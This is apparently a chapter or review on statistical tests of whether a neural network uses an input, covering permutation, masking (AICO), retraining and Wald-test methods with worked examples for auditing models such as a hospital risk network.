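Shuffling can also make the standard error from step 3 too small. The formula assumes that the differences are independent, but the replacement values all come from the 200 cases being tested. If those cases happen to have extreme values of $X_2$, all the differences rise together. In the two-input example, the formula gives a standard error of 0.025 when the true one is 0.049. The analyst can avoid this by drawing the replacements from a separate file, such as the training data, and the standard error is then correct for replacements from that file.

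### Tests on differences in output

Both kinds of test above need the true outcomes, which an auditor may not have. To measure use of the hospital flag, it is enough to reverse each patient's flag and record the absolute change in predicted risk, $c_i=|f(\tilde x_i)-f(x_i)|$. The auditor can then test whether the average change exceeds the tolerance $\tau$:

$$t=\frac{\bar c-\tau}{s_c/\sqrt N}$$

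Suppose the tolerance is 0.02, and the average change across 400 patients is 0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.06. Then $t$ = 0.006/0.003 = 2.0, and the one-sided p-value is about 0.02. A tolerance of zero would make the test pointless, because a change in even one case makes the average positive.

*Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2019) describes a test that also needs no outcomes but applies to a single prediction. The test replaces part of the case with plausible values $K$ times and counts how often the new output is at least as high as the real one. The p-value is again (1 + count)/(1 + $K$), and a small p-value means that the real output is unusually high compared with the outputs after replacement. In a photograph of two impalas, replacing the right-hand animal sharply lowered the predicted probability of "impala", while replacing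 the left-hand one barely lowered it.

The method doesn't suit the hospital flag, because an input with two common values never gets a small p-value, even when the output depends heavily on it. In the made-up hospital network from earlier, a patient of average age has a predicted risk of 0.67 at hospital A and 0.33 at hospital B. If half of similar patients are at A, about half of the replacements leave the flag and the predicted risk unchanged. The p-value for a patient at A is then about 0.5, although changing the flag halves the predicted risk.

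### AICO: masking and a sign test

Giesecke and colleagues mask the input instead of shuffling it. Their method, AICO (short for "Add-In COvariates"), takes its reference values from the training data. Independent test cases therefore give independent differences, without the problem that shuffling creates. In the July 2026 version the procedure is:

1. Choose the reference value. For a continuous input, use its mean in the training data. For a discrete input, use the most common value other than the case's own, which for a yes-or-no flag is simply the opposite value.
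2. For each of the $N$ test cases, compute the effect $\Delta_i$, which is the loss with the input masked minus the loss with its real value.
3. Count the positive effects, $n_+$.
4. Compute the probability that $N$ tosses of a fair coin would give at least $n_+$ heads:

$$p=\sum_{k=n_+}^{N}\binom{N}{k}\,2^{-N}$$

For the average-age patient at hospital A, masking the flag raises the cross-entropy from 0.41 to 1.10 if the patient has pneumonia, an effect of 0.69. If the patient does not have pneumonia, the effect is −0.69.

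The null hypothesis is that the median effect in the population is zero or negative. If the median is exactly zero, each effect is as likely to be positive as negative, so the number of positive effects has the same probabilities as the number of heads in fair coin tosses. If 61 of 100 effects are positive, p = 0.018. The calculation uses only the signs, so a few very large effects cannot distort it. The cases must be independent. For a model of mortgage payments with monthly records, Giesecke and colleagues averaged the losses within each mortgage to get one effect per mortgage.

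A simple sign test cannot have a type I error rate of exactly 5% because the number of positive effects is a whole number. With 100 cases, rejecting at 59 or more positive effects gives a rate of 4.4%, and rejecting at 58 or more gives 6.7%. AICO rejects at 59 or more and, at exactly 58, rejects at random with a probability of 26%, which brings the rate to 5%.

The p-value becomes random in the same way, as a uniform draw between the probability of more than $n_+$ heads and the probability of at least $n_+$ heads. For 61 positive effects the range is 0.010 to 0.018, which is below the 0.05 cut-off. For 58 it is 0.044 to 0.067, which includes the cut-off. Giesecke and colleagues recommend reporting both ends of the range and see little need to force a decision. That seems right for an audit, where a finding should not depend on a random draw. With thousands of cases the two ends are nearly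 equal.

The median effect also measures importance, and sorting the effects gives its confidence interval. With 100 cases, the interval from the 40th smallest to the 61st smallest effect contains the true median with 96.5% probability. If 61 effects are positive and 39 are not, the 40th smallest is the smallest positive one, so the interval only just excludes zero. AICO's own interval has a lower limit but no upper one. For 100 cases, the lower limit is the 42nd or 43rd smallest effect, chosen at random to make the coverage exactly 95%.

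### AICO in a simulation with 19 inputs

Giesecke and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with a known formula, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise:

$$Y=3+4x_1+x_1x_2+3x_3^2+2x_4x_5+6x_6+2\sin x_7+e^{x_8}+5x_9+3x_{10}+4x_{11}+5x_{12}+\varepsilon$$

Inputs 13 to 19 do not affect the outcome. The researchers trained a network with one hidden layer of 300 nodes on a million cases, and the network explained over 99% of the variance. In ten repetitions with 500,000 test cases each, AICO found all 12 relevant inputs every time and never flagged an irrelevant one.

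A larger comparison used 1,000 repetitions, each with 10,000 training cases and 5,000 test cases. The competitors were Tansey and colleagues' holdout randomization test, a conditional permutation test that favours plausible shuffles, and a test that retrains the network without the input. All four methods found the 12 relevant inputs in every repetition. The seven irrelevant inputs gave each method 7,000 chances of a false discovery:

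| Test | Irrelevant inputs flagged at the 5% level | At the 1% level |
|---|---|---|
| AICO | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| Holdout randomization test | 5.1% | 1.1% |
| Conditional permutation test | 6.4% | 1.4% |
| Retraining without the input | 10.3% | 5.3% |

AICO's low rate of flagging irrelevant inputs is weaker evidence in its favor than it seems. The holdout randomization test flagged them about 5% of the time, as a valid 5% test may do when its null hypothesis is true. AICO tests whether an input's median effect is above zero. A trained network usually responds slightly to irrelevant inputs, and masking them tends to improve its predictions a little. Their median effects are then below zero, where AICO rejects its null hypothesis less than 5% of the time.

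Conversely, a network can give an irrelevant input a slightly positive median effect. Giesecke and colleagues point out that flagging this input is an error about the outcome, but not about AICO's null hypothesis that the median effect is zero or negative. They therefore checked the type I error rate using only networks whose median effect for the input, estimated on 100 million cases, was zero or negative. For every irrelevant input, the average rejection rate over 10,000 fresh test sets per network was at or below the chosen level.

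The number of test cases AICO needed depended heavily on the task. In the simulation above, 500 were enough to find all 12 inputs in each of ten runs. With 100, AICO found input 2, which acts only by modifying the effect of input 1, in eight of the ten runs. When the researchers turned the outcome into a yes-or-no variable, AICO never found input 8 with 1,000 test cases, found it in five of ten runs with 10,000, and found it in all ten with 100,000.

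On the original task, AICO was more than 1,000 times as fast as the holdout randomization test, the next fastest of the four, and four times as fast as computing ordinary permutation importance. AICO needs only one extra prediction for each input in each case, whereas each of the other tests required training 19 more networks, either to model how each input depends on the others or to predict the outcome without it. These timings exclude training the original network, which an auditor does not have to do.

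### AICO and credit card defaults

Giesecke and colleagues also applied AICO to a model that predicts which of 30,000 Taiwanese cardholders would default, using 23 inputs. The model averages 100 sets of boosted decision trees, and the researchers report nearly identical results with neural networks. The tree model reached an AUC of 0.786 on 7,500 test cases.

Nine inputs were significant at the 1% level. Six record how late the cardholder's recent payments were, and the others are marital status, sex and age. The latest payment record had a median effect of 0.150 on the cross-entropy, compared with 0.002 each for marital status and sex and 0.0004 for age. Although its effect was small, sex had a p-value of about 10⁻³⁷.

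The researchers then repeated the test on the 4,029 single cardholders in the test set. Education, which had not been significant overall, had a p-value between 0.012 and 0.013 in this group. It was not significant among married cardholders.

### Use that AICO misses

AICO can overlook an input that the model uses, such as the amount of a cardholder's latest payment. Masking this input had a median effect of −0.012, with a 99% interval from −0.014 to −0.010 and a p-value that rounds to 1. Masking can change the loss only by changing the output, so the model uses this input. Its median effect is several times as large as that of sex or marital status but has the opposite sign, so AICO does not flag it.

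A likely reason is that a few large payments pull the average well above what most people pay. Masking then makes most cardholders look like better payers than they are, and since most of them did not default, the model's losses on them fall. The payment amount may still help the model identify the minority who do default.

A network can use an input without improving any of its predictions. For the network that adds half of a noise column to an otherwise perfect prediction, masking the noise with its mean of zero lowers the loss in every case. No effect is positive, so p = 1, even though masking changes the output by 0.40 on average if the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A scientist who shares Reyero Lobo and colleagues' view of importance may welcome this result. But it is a serious gap for an auditor, because a model that raises the risk scores of one hospital's patients for no medical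 reason is worse than one that does so with some justification.

AICO also misses an input that the network uses if the input helps in fewer than half of the cases. If the effect is 0.50 for 400 patients and −0.01 for another 600, the average effect is 0.19, but the median is −0.01 and the sign test has a p-value of almost exactly 1. A t-test would reject the hypothesis that the average effect is zero, with $t$ of about 25. Testing subgroups, as Giesecke and colleagues did with single cardholders, can also help if the auditor knows in advance which subgroups to test.

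When a network uses an input for only a few cases, an auditor can adapt the sign test by counting changes in output. Suppose the standard is that reversing the flag may move the predicted risk by more than 0.05 for at most 1% of patients. If the risk moves that much for 6 patients in a random sample of 200, the p-value is the probability of at least 6 successes in 200 trials with a success rate of 1%, which is 0.016. The auditor does not need to know the patients' outcomes for this version, which counts changes whether they make the predictions better or worse.

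### How the reference value changes the answer

Masking an input has no effect on a case whose own value equals the reference value. If 70% of patients are at hospital A and the analyst masks every flag with "A", the effect is zero for those patients. At most 30% of the effects can be positive, so the sign test will not reject the null hypothesis, even if the network uses the flag. Giesecke and colleagues avoid this by requiring the reference value for a discrete input to differ from the case's own value. When they used the mean for such inputs instead, they detected one of the relevant inputs less often in the yes-or-no task.

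With correlated inputs, the choice of mask value can reverse the result. In the two-input example, masking $X_2$ with its mean of zero gives a positive effect in 81% of cases, so AICO will flag it in any sizeable sample. Masking it instead with its average given $X_1$, which is $0.95X_1$, gives a positive effect in only 10% of cases, so AICO will almost never flag it. The network puts half of its weight on $X_2$ either way. The conditional average supplies nearly the same information about the outcome as $X_1$, with less noise than the real $X_2$.

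Giesecke and colleagues met the same problem with inputs 15 and 16 of their simulation, which are irrelevant but have a correlation of 0.85. Over 2,000 repetitions at the 5% level, AICO flagged them 117 and 118 times, and each of the other irrelevant inputs at most twice. Setting one of the pair to its mean while the other keeps an extreme value produces combinations that are rare in the training data, where the network's output is unreliable. When the researchers masked each continuous input with its average given the other inputs and averaged three networks instead of using one, the counts for the pair fell to 0 and 1. The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the masking, which is the only one of the two changes that an auditor of one fixed model can make.

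The result also depends on how the test treats the other inputs. One variant of AICO masks every input and then restores only the one under test. In the original simulation, this variant never detected input 4 or input 5. These inputs affect the outcome only through their product, so restoring one while the other stays at its mean of zero doesn't change the true outcome.

For a flag with two values, the opposite value is the natural reference. With three hospitals, using the most common other value as the reference can miss a difference between them. Suppose A has 50% of patients, B has 30% and C has 20%. AICO then masks patients from B and C as A, and patients from A as B, so it never compares B with C. If the network treats A and B alike but C differently, masking changes the output for only 20% of patients, and the sign test will not reject. An auditor who runs every patient through the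 network with each of the three values will see that C is treated differently.

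## Testing by retraining the network on shuffled or reduced data

Unlike fixed-model tests, refit tests show how the training procedure responds to an input that carries no information. The analyst shuffles or removes a column of the data, trains new networks, and compares them with the original.

### Shuffling one input and training again

Mandel and Barnett measure how steeply the prediction changes with an input, using the partial derivative $\partial\hat y_i/\partial x_{ij}$, which can differ from case to case. For the average-age patient in the made-up hospital network, the slope for the flag is 0.26 at both of its values. Changing the flag raises the predicted risk by more than that, from 0.33 to 0.67, because the slope is larger between those values.

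The test for one input has five steps:

1. Train a network on the $n$ cases, compute the slope at each of them, and average the squares so that rises and falls cannot cancel:

$$T=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(\frac{\partial\hat y_i}{\partial x_{ij}}\Bigr)^2$$

2. Shuffle the input's column in the training data and leave everything else in place.
3. Train a new network on the shuffled data and compute its own mean squared slope, $T_b$.
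4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $B$ new networks.
5. Take as the p-value the share of new networks with $T_b\ge T$. (Adding 1 to the count and to $B$ is safer, as before.)

Mandel and Barnett state the null hypothesis as a slope of zero at every case, but ordinary training almost never produces such a network. The comparison actually tests whether the input is independent of the outcome and the other inputs taken together, as the shuffle test without retraining does. If it is, the original network is one of $B+1$ interchangeable networks, provided the analyst trained and tuned them all in the same way. Because the null hypothesis includes independence from the other inputs, the test flags irrelevant inputs too often when inputs are correlated.

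The main simulations avoided that problem by using four independent, normally distributed inputs. Each data set had 500 cases, and the researchers tested the fourth input with 500 permutations, using networks with one or two hidden layers. They repeated this on 500 data sets for each of three kinds of formula: linear, smoothly curved, and kinked.

When the fourth input had no effect, the single-layer version rejected the null hypothesis in 3.0% of the linear data sets and 2.6% of the curved ones. The two-layer version rejected it in 5.6% and 2.4%. If all the networks had been trained identically, the rate should have been about 5.2% (26/501), and three of these four rates are too low to be explained by chance. One possible reason is that the researchers tuned the settings only on the original data. For the kinked formula they report 2.8% and 2.6%, but the printed formula still contains the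 fourth input in another term, so it is unclear whether these are type I error rates.

The researchers compared the power of their test with that of linear regression and of a generalised additive model, which adds up one smooth curve per input. On linear data, all the methods did about equally well. On curved data, the network test did about as well as the additive model, and linear regression did much worse. The network test clearly beat both only on the kinked data.

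### Testing whether an effect is a straight line

Mandel and Barnett's second test checks whether the slope is the same everywhere, as it would be if the input had a linear effect. They subtract the average slope from each case's slope, fit a smooth curve to the differences, and use the mean of the curve's squared coefficients as the test statistic.

To test whether an input's effect is nonlinear, they fit an additive model in which that input can have only a straight-line effect. They shuffle this model's errors across cases and add them back to its predictions. This produces new outcomes in which the tested input has a linear effect and the other inputs keep their curved effects. They train a network on each new set of outcomes to get one comparison value. Shuffling the input itself would not give a suitable comparison, because it would remove the linear effect as well.

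They tried this on 300 data sets, each with 500 cases and five independent inputs, using 40 hidden nodes and 500 permutations. The test rejected linearity in 5% of data sets for the input with a linear effect. It rejected linearity in 100% for the quadratic and cubic effects, 94% for the absolute value and 86% for the sine wave. The outcomes were sums of one-input effects, which suits an additive model. If inputs interact, the analyst has to add the interactions to the model by hand.

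An input with no effect also has a constant slope of zero, so a non-significant result cannot distinguish a linear effect from no effect. The analyst needs the first test to decide between them.

### Concussion scores and Parkinson's genes

Mandel and Barnett applied both tests to 544 records from a study of concussion in teenagers. One network predicted a total symptom score from ratings of headache and dizziness and two measures of how the pupil reacts to light. The tests found that headache and dizziness were associated with the total, with no evidence that either relationship was nonlinear (p = 0.642 and 0.158). Both ratings are among the items added up to give the total, so finding these associations is a useful check on the tests. Neither pupil measure was significantly associated with the total (p = 0.100 and 0.442).

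The second application used genetic data on 2,890 people, of whom 1,760 had Parkinson's disease. The network test flagged two of three genes that earlier studies had linked to the disease, SNCA and PLXNA4 (p = 0.010), but not the third, SPPL3 (p = 0.086). It flagged neither of two comparison genes. Linear regression and an additive model gave the same results for all five genes at the 5% level, so retraining the network did not change any of the conclusions here.

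The paper reports its smallest p-values as "< 0.001". All the other p-values from the network tests are multiples of 0.002, which suggests the tests used 500 permutations, so the smallest p-values should be reported as 0.002.

### Shuffling the outcome instead

Testing 20 inputs with 500 permutations each means training 10,000 networks. On one machine, this takes 28 hours at ten seconds per network, or 417 days at an hour per network. Mandel and Barnett themselves consider the test impractical for very large networks.

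Biswas and colleagues (2025), in *A Target Permutation Test for Statistical Significance of Feature Importance*, reduce the computation needed by shuffling the outcome. They train a network on the real data and compute each input's mean absolute slope, then repeat both steps with shuffled outcomes. Each new network supplies a comparison value for every input, so 500 trainings cover all 20 inputs. Shuffling only the outcomes also preserves the relationships among the inputs. In one simulation, an irrelevant input did not reach significance even when its correlation with the three relevant inputs was 0.9.

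This test has a different null hypothesis, that no input predicts the outcome, because the comparison networks are trained on shuffled outcomes, which breaks the link with all the inputs at once. For any model worth deploying, that hypothesis is already known to be false. The researchers acknowledge that their test cannot isolate what one input contributes given the others.

When a null hypothesis is true, p-values should spread evenly between 0 and 1, but in simulations by Biswas and colleagues, the irrelevant inputs had p-values close to 1 in the neural networks. Overly large comparison values are a likelier explanation than theirs, which is that networks are good at recognising irrelevant inputs.

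A linear model shows why. In one simulation, the outcome is $0.8X_1+0.6X_2+0.7X_3$ plus noise, and the inputs and the noise each have variance 1, so the outcome has variance 0.64 + 0.36 + 0.49 + 1 = 2.49. On the real data, the noise left after fitting the three effects has variance 1. On the shuffled data, all 2.49 is noise, so the slopes that arise by chance are √2.49 = 1.58 times as large. An irrelevant input is therefore significant at the 5% level only if its slope exceeds 1.96 × 1.58 = 3.1 standard errors, which happens in 0.2% of data sets instead of 5%.

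A weak but real effect has to exceed the same raised threshold, which increases with the strength of the other inputs. If the coefficient of $X_1$ were 10 instead of 0.8, another input's slope would have to be about 20 standard errors to be significant. In a simulation where one input had a coefficient of 1, two others became significant only once their coefficients reached 0.14. A hospital flag with a modest effect could likewise go undetected because the blood tests predict pneumonia well.

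The method did better at shortening a list of inputs. On a credit data set with 23 inputs, models that used only the 12 with p-values of 0.10 or less were as accurate as models that used all 23.

### Dropping an input and training again

A developer who wants to know whether an input is worth having can train a network without it and compare the errors on new cases. Statisticians know this as leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO. *High-Dimensional Inference Based on the Leave-One-Covariate-Out LASSO Path* (2020) gives the usual measure, where $\hat\mu$ is the full model and $\hat\mu_{(-j)}$ the model without input $j$:

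$$|Y_{\text{new}}-\hat\mu_{(-j)}(X_{\text{new}})|-|Y_{\text{new}}-\hat\mu(X_{\text{new}})|$$

Twenty inputs need only 21 trainings. Dai, Shen and Pan (2021), in *Significance Tests of Feature Relevance for a Black-Box Learner*, turn the idea into a test that also works for groups of inputs, such as a region of an image:

1. Split the data into a training part and a test part.
2. Make a copy of both parts in which the tested inputs have the same constant value in every case.
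3. Train one network on the original training part and another on the copy.
4. For each test case, subtract the first network's loss from the second's.
5. Divide the mean difference by its standard error and compare the result with a normal distribution.

The null hypothesis is that the inputs are irrelevant in the risk-based sense, meaning that the best possible predictor would perform equally well without them. It is not a hypothesis about either network.

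The test as listed can give false positives when the inputs are irrelevant. In that case the two networks learn nearly the same function, so the differences in loss and their standard error both shrink towards zero. One network will still have trained slightly better by chance, and dividing the small average difference by a tiny standard error can make it look significant. More data make the problem worse. In a simulation by Dai and colleagues, the type I error rate at the 5% level was 8.3% with 2,000 cases, 10.9% with 6,000 and 19.3% with 10,000. The same flaw may explain why retraining without the input gave the most false discoveries in the comparison by Giesecke and colleagues.

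Dai and colleagues offer two remedies. The first adds random noise to each difference, which keeps the standard error from vanishing, and it brought the three rates to between 5.3% and 6.1%. The second tests the two networks on separate halves of the test cases. It brought the rates to between 4.7% and 5.1% but reduces power. In another simulation with 10,000 cases, the tested group contained a few relevant inputs among irrelevant ones. The version with noise detected the group in 89% of data sets, compared with 19% for the version with separate halves.

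Both versions assume that the networks come close to the best possible predictors. When the researchers used networks half as wide as the one that generated the outcomes, a variant that adds noise and combines several random splits rejected a true null hypothesis 14% of the time.

Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, also use separate cases for the two models, and they add a threshold $\beta$ for the smallest loss of accuracy that matters. With accuracies $v$ and $v_{-j}$ and standard errors $s$ and $s_{-j}$, the statistic is

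$$t=\frac{v-v_{-j}-\beta}{\sqrt{s^2+s_{-j}^2}}$$

Suppose a network with the hospital flag classifies 86% of 1,000 patients correctly, and a network without it classifies 83% of another 1,000 correctly. The standard error of the difference is 0.016. With $\beta=0$, $t$ is 1.86 and the one-sided p-value is 0.03. If the developer regards a loss of one percentage point as negligible ($\beta=0.01$), $t$ falls to 1.24 and the p-value rises to 0.11.

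Refitting can miss inputs that substitute for each other, as it did with the correlated pairs described earlier. Dai and colleagues trained networks to recognise seven facial expressions and tested regions of the face. Neither eye was significant alone (p = 0.16 and 0.36), but the two eyes together were (p = 0.006). Refitting would give the same results even if the existing network being tested used only the left eye.

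### Lazy training and other shortcuts

Even 21 trainings are too many if each takes weeks. Gao, Stevens and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks*, replace the second training with a small correction to the trained weights $\theta$. They set the input to its mean in every case, and approximate the output after a weight change $\omega$ by a straight line:

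$$f_{\theta+\omega}(x)\approx f_\theta(x)+\omega^\top\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)$ lists how much the output changes with each weight. Finding the $\omega$ that best restores the predictions is now a linear regression with a penalty on large changes, which standard software can solve directly. This is called "lazy training" because the weights hardly move.

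*Reliable and scalable variable importance estimation via warm-start and early stopping* (Sun and Raskutti, 2024) uses ordinary training but starts it from the trained weights and stops after a limited number of steps.

Both shortcuts first mask an input to the original network and measure the rise in loss, which is a fixed-model measure. The correction then removes whatever part of that rise a different network could recover from the other inputs. Gao and colleagues write that masking is best suited to measuring how much a variable affects a model, whereas they want to know how much it affects the response. In the two-input example, the best predictor is $X_1$ itself. Masking $X_1$ with its mean raises the squared error by 1, while refitting without it raises the error by 0.0975. Gao and colleagues call the larger figure an overestimate, but for an auditor it correctly measures how much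 $X_1$ affects that model.

Singh, Pennella and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification*, extend the method to yes-or-no outcomes by replacing the linear regression with a logistic one. They simulated 5,000 cases with nine relevant inputs and one irrelevant one, and trained networks with two hidden layers of 50 nodes:

| Rejection rate at the 5% level | Lazy training | Dai and colleagues' software |
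|---|---|---|
| Nine relevant inputs, linear formula | 100% | 74–98% |
| Nine relevant inputs, nonlinear formula | 96–100% | 2–85% |
| Irrelevant input, linear formula | 5.9% | 2.0% |
| Irrelevant input, nonlinear formula | 4.7% | 2.0% |

Lazy training was also roughly four to five times as fast. These simulations support the method better than its theory does. The proof requires the number of weights to grow more slowly than $\sqrt n/\log n$, where $n$ is the number of cases. For 5,000 cases, that expression is about 8, while the networks had about 3,000 weights. The condition concerns growth, so it sets no limit at a single sample size, but 3,000 is far above 8.

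In an experiment on images of handwritten digits, the final correction took about 4.5 seconds, while a full retraining took 11 to 25. But choosing the size of the penalty took 30 further fits, and counting those, a single retraining may well have been faster. The method also runs into memory limits on very large data sets, because it needs a table with one row and one column for every case.

The digits also show that the two questions can have very different answers. Singh and colleagues trained a network to tell 8s from 9s, then tested the effect of removing the bottom half of each image. Masking that half raised the original network's cross-entropy by 1.050. Retraining without it raised the loss by only 0.075, and the lazy-training estimate of this increase was 0.129. A network that always assigns each digit a probability of 50% has a cross-entropy of 0.69, so the masked network did worse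 than guessing. The original network relied heavily on the bottom half, but a new one could do almost as well with the top half alone.

### What a refit test can tell an auditor

In Mandel and Barnett's test, the analyst computes one number, $T$, from the deployed network and compares it with 500 numbers from networks that nobody will deploy. The p-value therefore depends on how steep a slope the training procedure tends to produce for an uninformative input.

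Suppose one developer trains on few records and gets a network whose mean squared slope for the hospital flag is 0.07, about the value for the average-age patient in the made-up network. Because there is so little data, 150 of the 500 networks trained on shuffled flags also reach 0.07, and p = 151/501 = 0.30. Another developer has millions of records and gets a value of 0.0001, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.01. None of the shuffled networks reaches that value, so p = 0.002. An auditor who relied on the p-values would clear the first network, in which the flag can double a patient's estimated risk, and object to the second, which barely responds to the flag.

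Drop-and-refit tests have the same limitation. In the two-input example, refitting without $X_2$ lowers the error, although the deployed network puts half its weight on $X_2$. Williamson and colleagues warn of the reverse mistake, in which a measure of one fixed algorithm can make a valuable input look unimportant because that algorithm makes little use of it. Their warning is right for studies of the input, but a study of the algorithm should report that it makes little use of the input.

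A refit test also needs the training data, code and settings, but an outside auditor may only be able to query the model. Substituting a simpler network makes the evidence even more indirect. To save computing time, Biswas and colleagues substituted a small network, with hidden layers of 32 and 16 nodes, for two larger types of network. Both the slopes and the values they were compared with therefore came from the substitute.

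For some audits, though, the training procedure is the right thing to test. If a hospital retrains its model every month, this month's network will soon be replaced, so the auditor needs to know what the procedure tends to learn from data like the hospital's, allowing for variation between training runs.

A refit test can also help explain a dependence that a fixed-model test has found. If networks trained on shuffled flags respond to the flag as strongly as the deployed network does, the dependence may be an accident of training, and more data or a stronger penalty on large weights may reduce it. If they respond much less, the records probably contain a link between hospital and outcome, directly or through other inputs, and the next network is likely to learn it again.

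If a developer defends using the flag by saying the model needs it for accuracy, a drop-and-refit test on held-out patients measures how much accuracy the model would lose without it.

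## Tests from weights and gradients, without resampling

Retraining a network hundreds of times shows how much a statistic varies by chance. Linear regression software calculates this variation with a formula, so it can report a p-value for every coefficient after a single fit. Statisticians have derived similar formulas for neural networks, but they are approximations that become more accurate as the number of cases grows. To use them, the analyst must be able to read the network's weights or compute its gradients.

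### The Wald test

McInerney and Burke test whether all the weights leaving an input are zero. They use the Wald test, which measures how many standard errors the fitted values lie from zero. For input $j$ of a network with one hidden layer of $q$ nodes, the steps are:

1. Train the network to minimise its loss plus a ridge penalty, which is $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights, leaving out the intercepts. McInerney and Burke set $\lambda$ to 0.01.
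2. Compute $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss without the penalty. It measures how sharply the loss curves around the fitted weights.
3. Estimate how the fitted weights would vary between samples, with $I$ as the identity matrix:

$$\hat\Sigma=(H+2\lambda I)^{-1}\,H\,(H+2\lambda I)^{-1}$$

4. Take the $q$ weights leaving the input, $\hat\omega_j$, and the part of $\hat\Sigma$ that belongs to them, and compute

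$$W_j=\hat\omega_j^{\top}\,\hat\Sigma_j^{-1}\,\hat\omega_j$$

5. Compare $W_j$ with a chi-square distribution, which describes a sum of squared standard normal values. The number of values in the sum is its degrees of freedom. Here it is the sum of the diagonal entries of $(H+2\lambda I)^{-1}H$ for the input's weights.

Without a penalty, the degrees of freedom would equal $q$. The penalty makes each weight count as less than one degree of freedom. If the weights could be estimated separately, a weight with curvature $h$ would count as $h/(h+2\lambda)$, which is 0.99 for a curvature of 1.56 and 0.5 for a curvature of 0.02.

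In the made-up hospital network, the flag has a weight of 2 to the first hidden node and 0 to the second. Suppose the standard errors are 0.8 and 0.5 and the two estimates are uncorrelated. Then $W$ = (2/0.8)² + 0 = 6.25, and with two degrees of freedom p = 0.044. If the network had four more hidden nodes, each with a flag weight of zero, $W$ would still be 6.25, but p would rise to 0.40 because the test would have six degrees of freedom.

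The Wald test's null hypothesis concerns the weights that training would approach with unlimited data from the same source, not the deployed network's weights, which an auditor can read directly. The test therefore assesses whether an input is relevant to the outcome, as modeled by one family of networks, rather than whether the deployed network uses it.

### Equivalent weights and redundant nodes

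Different weights can define the same network. The first node of the hospital network computes the logistic function of $-1+\text{age}+2\times\text{flag}$, and the output node multiplies the result by 3 and adds an intercept of −2. Because $\phi(-z)=1-\phi(z)$ for the logistic function $\phi$, an analyst can reverse the signs of the first node's intercept and weights, change the 3 to −3 and raise the output intercept to 1 without changing any prediction. The flag's weight to the first node is then −2 instead of 2, so the sign of that weight alone does not show whether the flag raises or lowers the risk.

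The order of the hidden nodes is also arbitrary, so a network with $q$ hidden nodes has $2^q\,q!$ equivalent sets of weights, which is 8 for two nodes and 46,080 for six. The joint Wald test gives the same result for all of them because flipping or reordering the nodes changes the weights and their covariances together. Tests of single weights are harder to interpret. McInerney and Burke had to match the nodes of each fitted network with those of the true one before comparing such tests across simulated data sets.

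Redundant nodes cause more serious trouble. A hidden node is redundant if its output weight is zero, if its value is the same in every case, or if the weighted sum entering it always equals another node's sum or its negative. The network could then make the same predictions with fewer nodes. When a node's output weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing a prediction. Without a penalty, the loss is flat in those directions, so $H$ has no inverse and the standard errors don't exist.

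Because of this ambiguity, *A Sieve Quasi-likelihood Ratio Test for Neural Networks* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) rules out the classical Wald test for networks. McInerney and Burke address this by keeping the network small and adding the ridge penalty, which makes the matrix invertible in most cases.

The penalty also shrinks the standard errors of weights with low curvature. For a single weight with curvature $h$, the variance formula reduces to $h/(h+2\lambda)^2$, which tends to zero as $h$ does. With $\lambda=0.01$, a weight with a curvature of 0.000001 gets a standard error of 0.05, whereas the formula without a penalty would give 1,000. The smaller figure would be right if training always reached the same solution, because the penalty would then pull the weight close to zero in every sample. It is far too small if training ends in different places on different samples.

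### When the Wald test gives false positives

McInerney and Burke tried the test on data from networks whose weights they had chosen. There were six independent, normally distributed inputs, of which either five or three were active, meaning that they had non-zero weights. For each setting the researchers simulated 1,000 data sets, and each time they trained a network of the same shape from ten random starting points. A test at the 5% level wrongly flagged the first inactive input at these rates:

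| Hidden nodes | Active inputs | 500 cases | 1,000 cases | 2,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5.0% | 5.4% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 3 | 5.5% | 3.9% | 4.2% |
| 4 | 5 | 3.8% | 4.8% | 5.7% |
| 4 | 3 | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.7% |
| 6 | 5 | 5.3% | 6.4% | 3.5% |
| 6 | 3 | 48.9% | 32.0% | 29.9% |

The test works well in every row but the last, where more data did not reliably help. For the other two inactive inputs, the error rates were 33% and 35% with 1,000 cases and 37% and 34% with 2,000.

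The standard errors were much too small in this setting. With 500 cases, the fitted weight from the first inactive input to the first hidden node had a standard deviation of 1.42 across the simulated data sets, while the formula gave an average standard error of 0.40. With 2,000 cases, the figures were 0.96 and 0.24. Six nodes are more than a function of three inputs needs, so quite different weights can probably fit the data almost equally well, and the formula misses the variation between those solutions.

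The penalty also made the problem harder to notice. Without it, the covariance matrix was usable in only 30% to 46% of the data sets with six nodes and three active inputs, so an analyst would often have had a warning. With the penalty, the matrix was usable in at least 96% of them, so the test ran but was often wrong.

McInerney and Burke recommend a small ridge penalty and a hidden layer no larger than the input layer. The failing networks met both recommendations, with six inputs and six hidden nodes. The number of active inputs seems to matter more, but an analyst who already knew that number would have less need for the test. It is safer to choose the smallest network that predicts well and to distrust any p-value that changes when a hidden node is added or removed.

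### Medical charges and covariate-effect plots

One insurance example uses data on 1,338 people in the United States and the medical expenses charged to their plans in a year. In cross-validation, which tests a model on data left out of its training, a network with two hidden nodes had a typical prediction error of $4,634, compared with $6,107 for linear regression. Adding more hidden nodes brought no further improvement.

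In the two-node network, the Wald test gave significant results for age, body mass index, number of children, smoking and living in the south-west. McInerney and Burke then repeated the test with three, four and five hidden nodes. Body mass index, children and smoking were significant every time. Age was significant with two, three and five nodes but not with four.

Age affects medical costs however many nodes the network has, and the four-node network may still use age despite this result. An auditor could check this by changing the age in a few records and rerunning the network. McInerney and Burke warn that tests on the weights leading into a hidden node can mislead when that node is itself not significant, and none of their networks had more than three significant nodes.

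To show the direction and size of an effect, McInerney and Burke add a plot that plays the part of a regression coefficient. For a chosen starting value $x$ and step $d$, they set the input to $x$ in all $n$ cases, then to $x+d$, and average the difference in the predictions:

$$\hat\beta_j(x,d)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[f(x+d,\,x_{i,-j})-f(x,\,x_{i,-j})\bigr]$$

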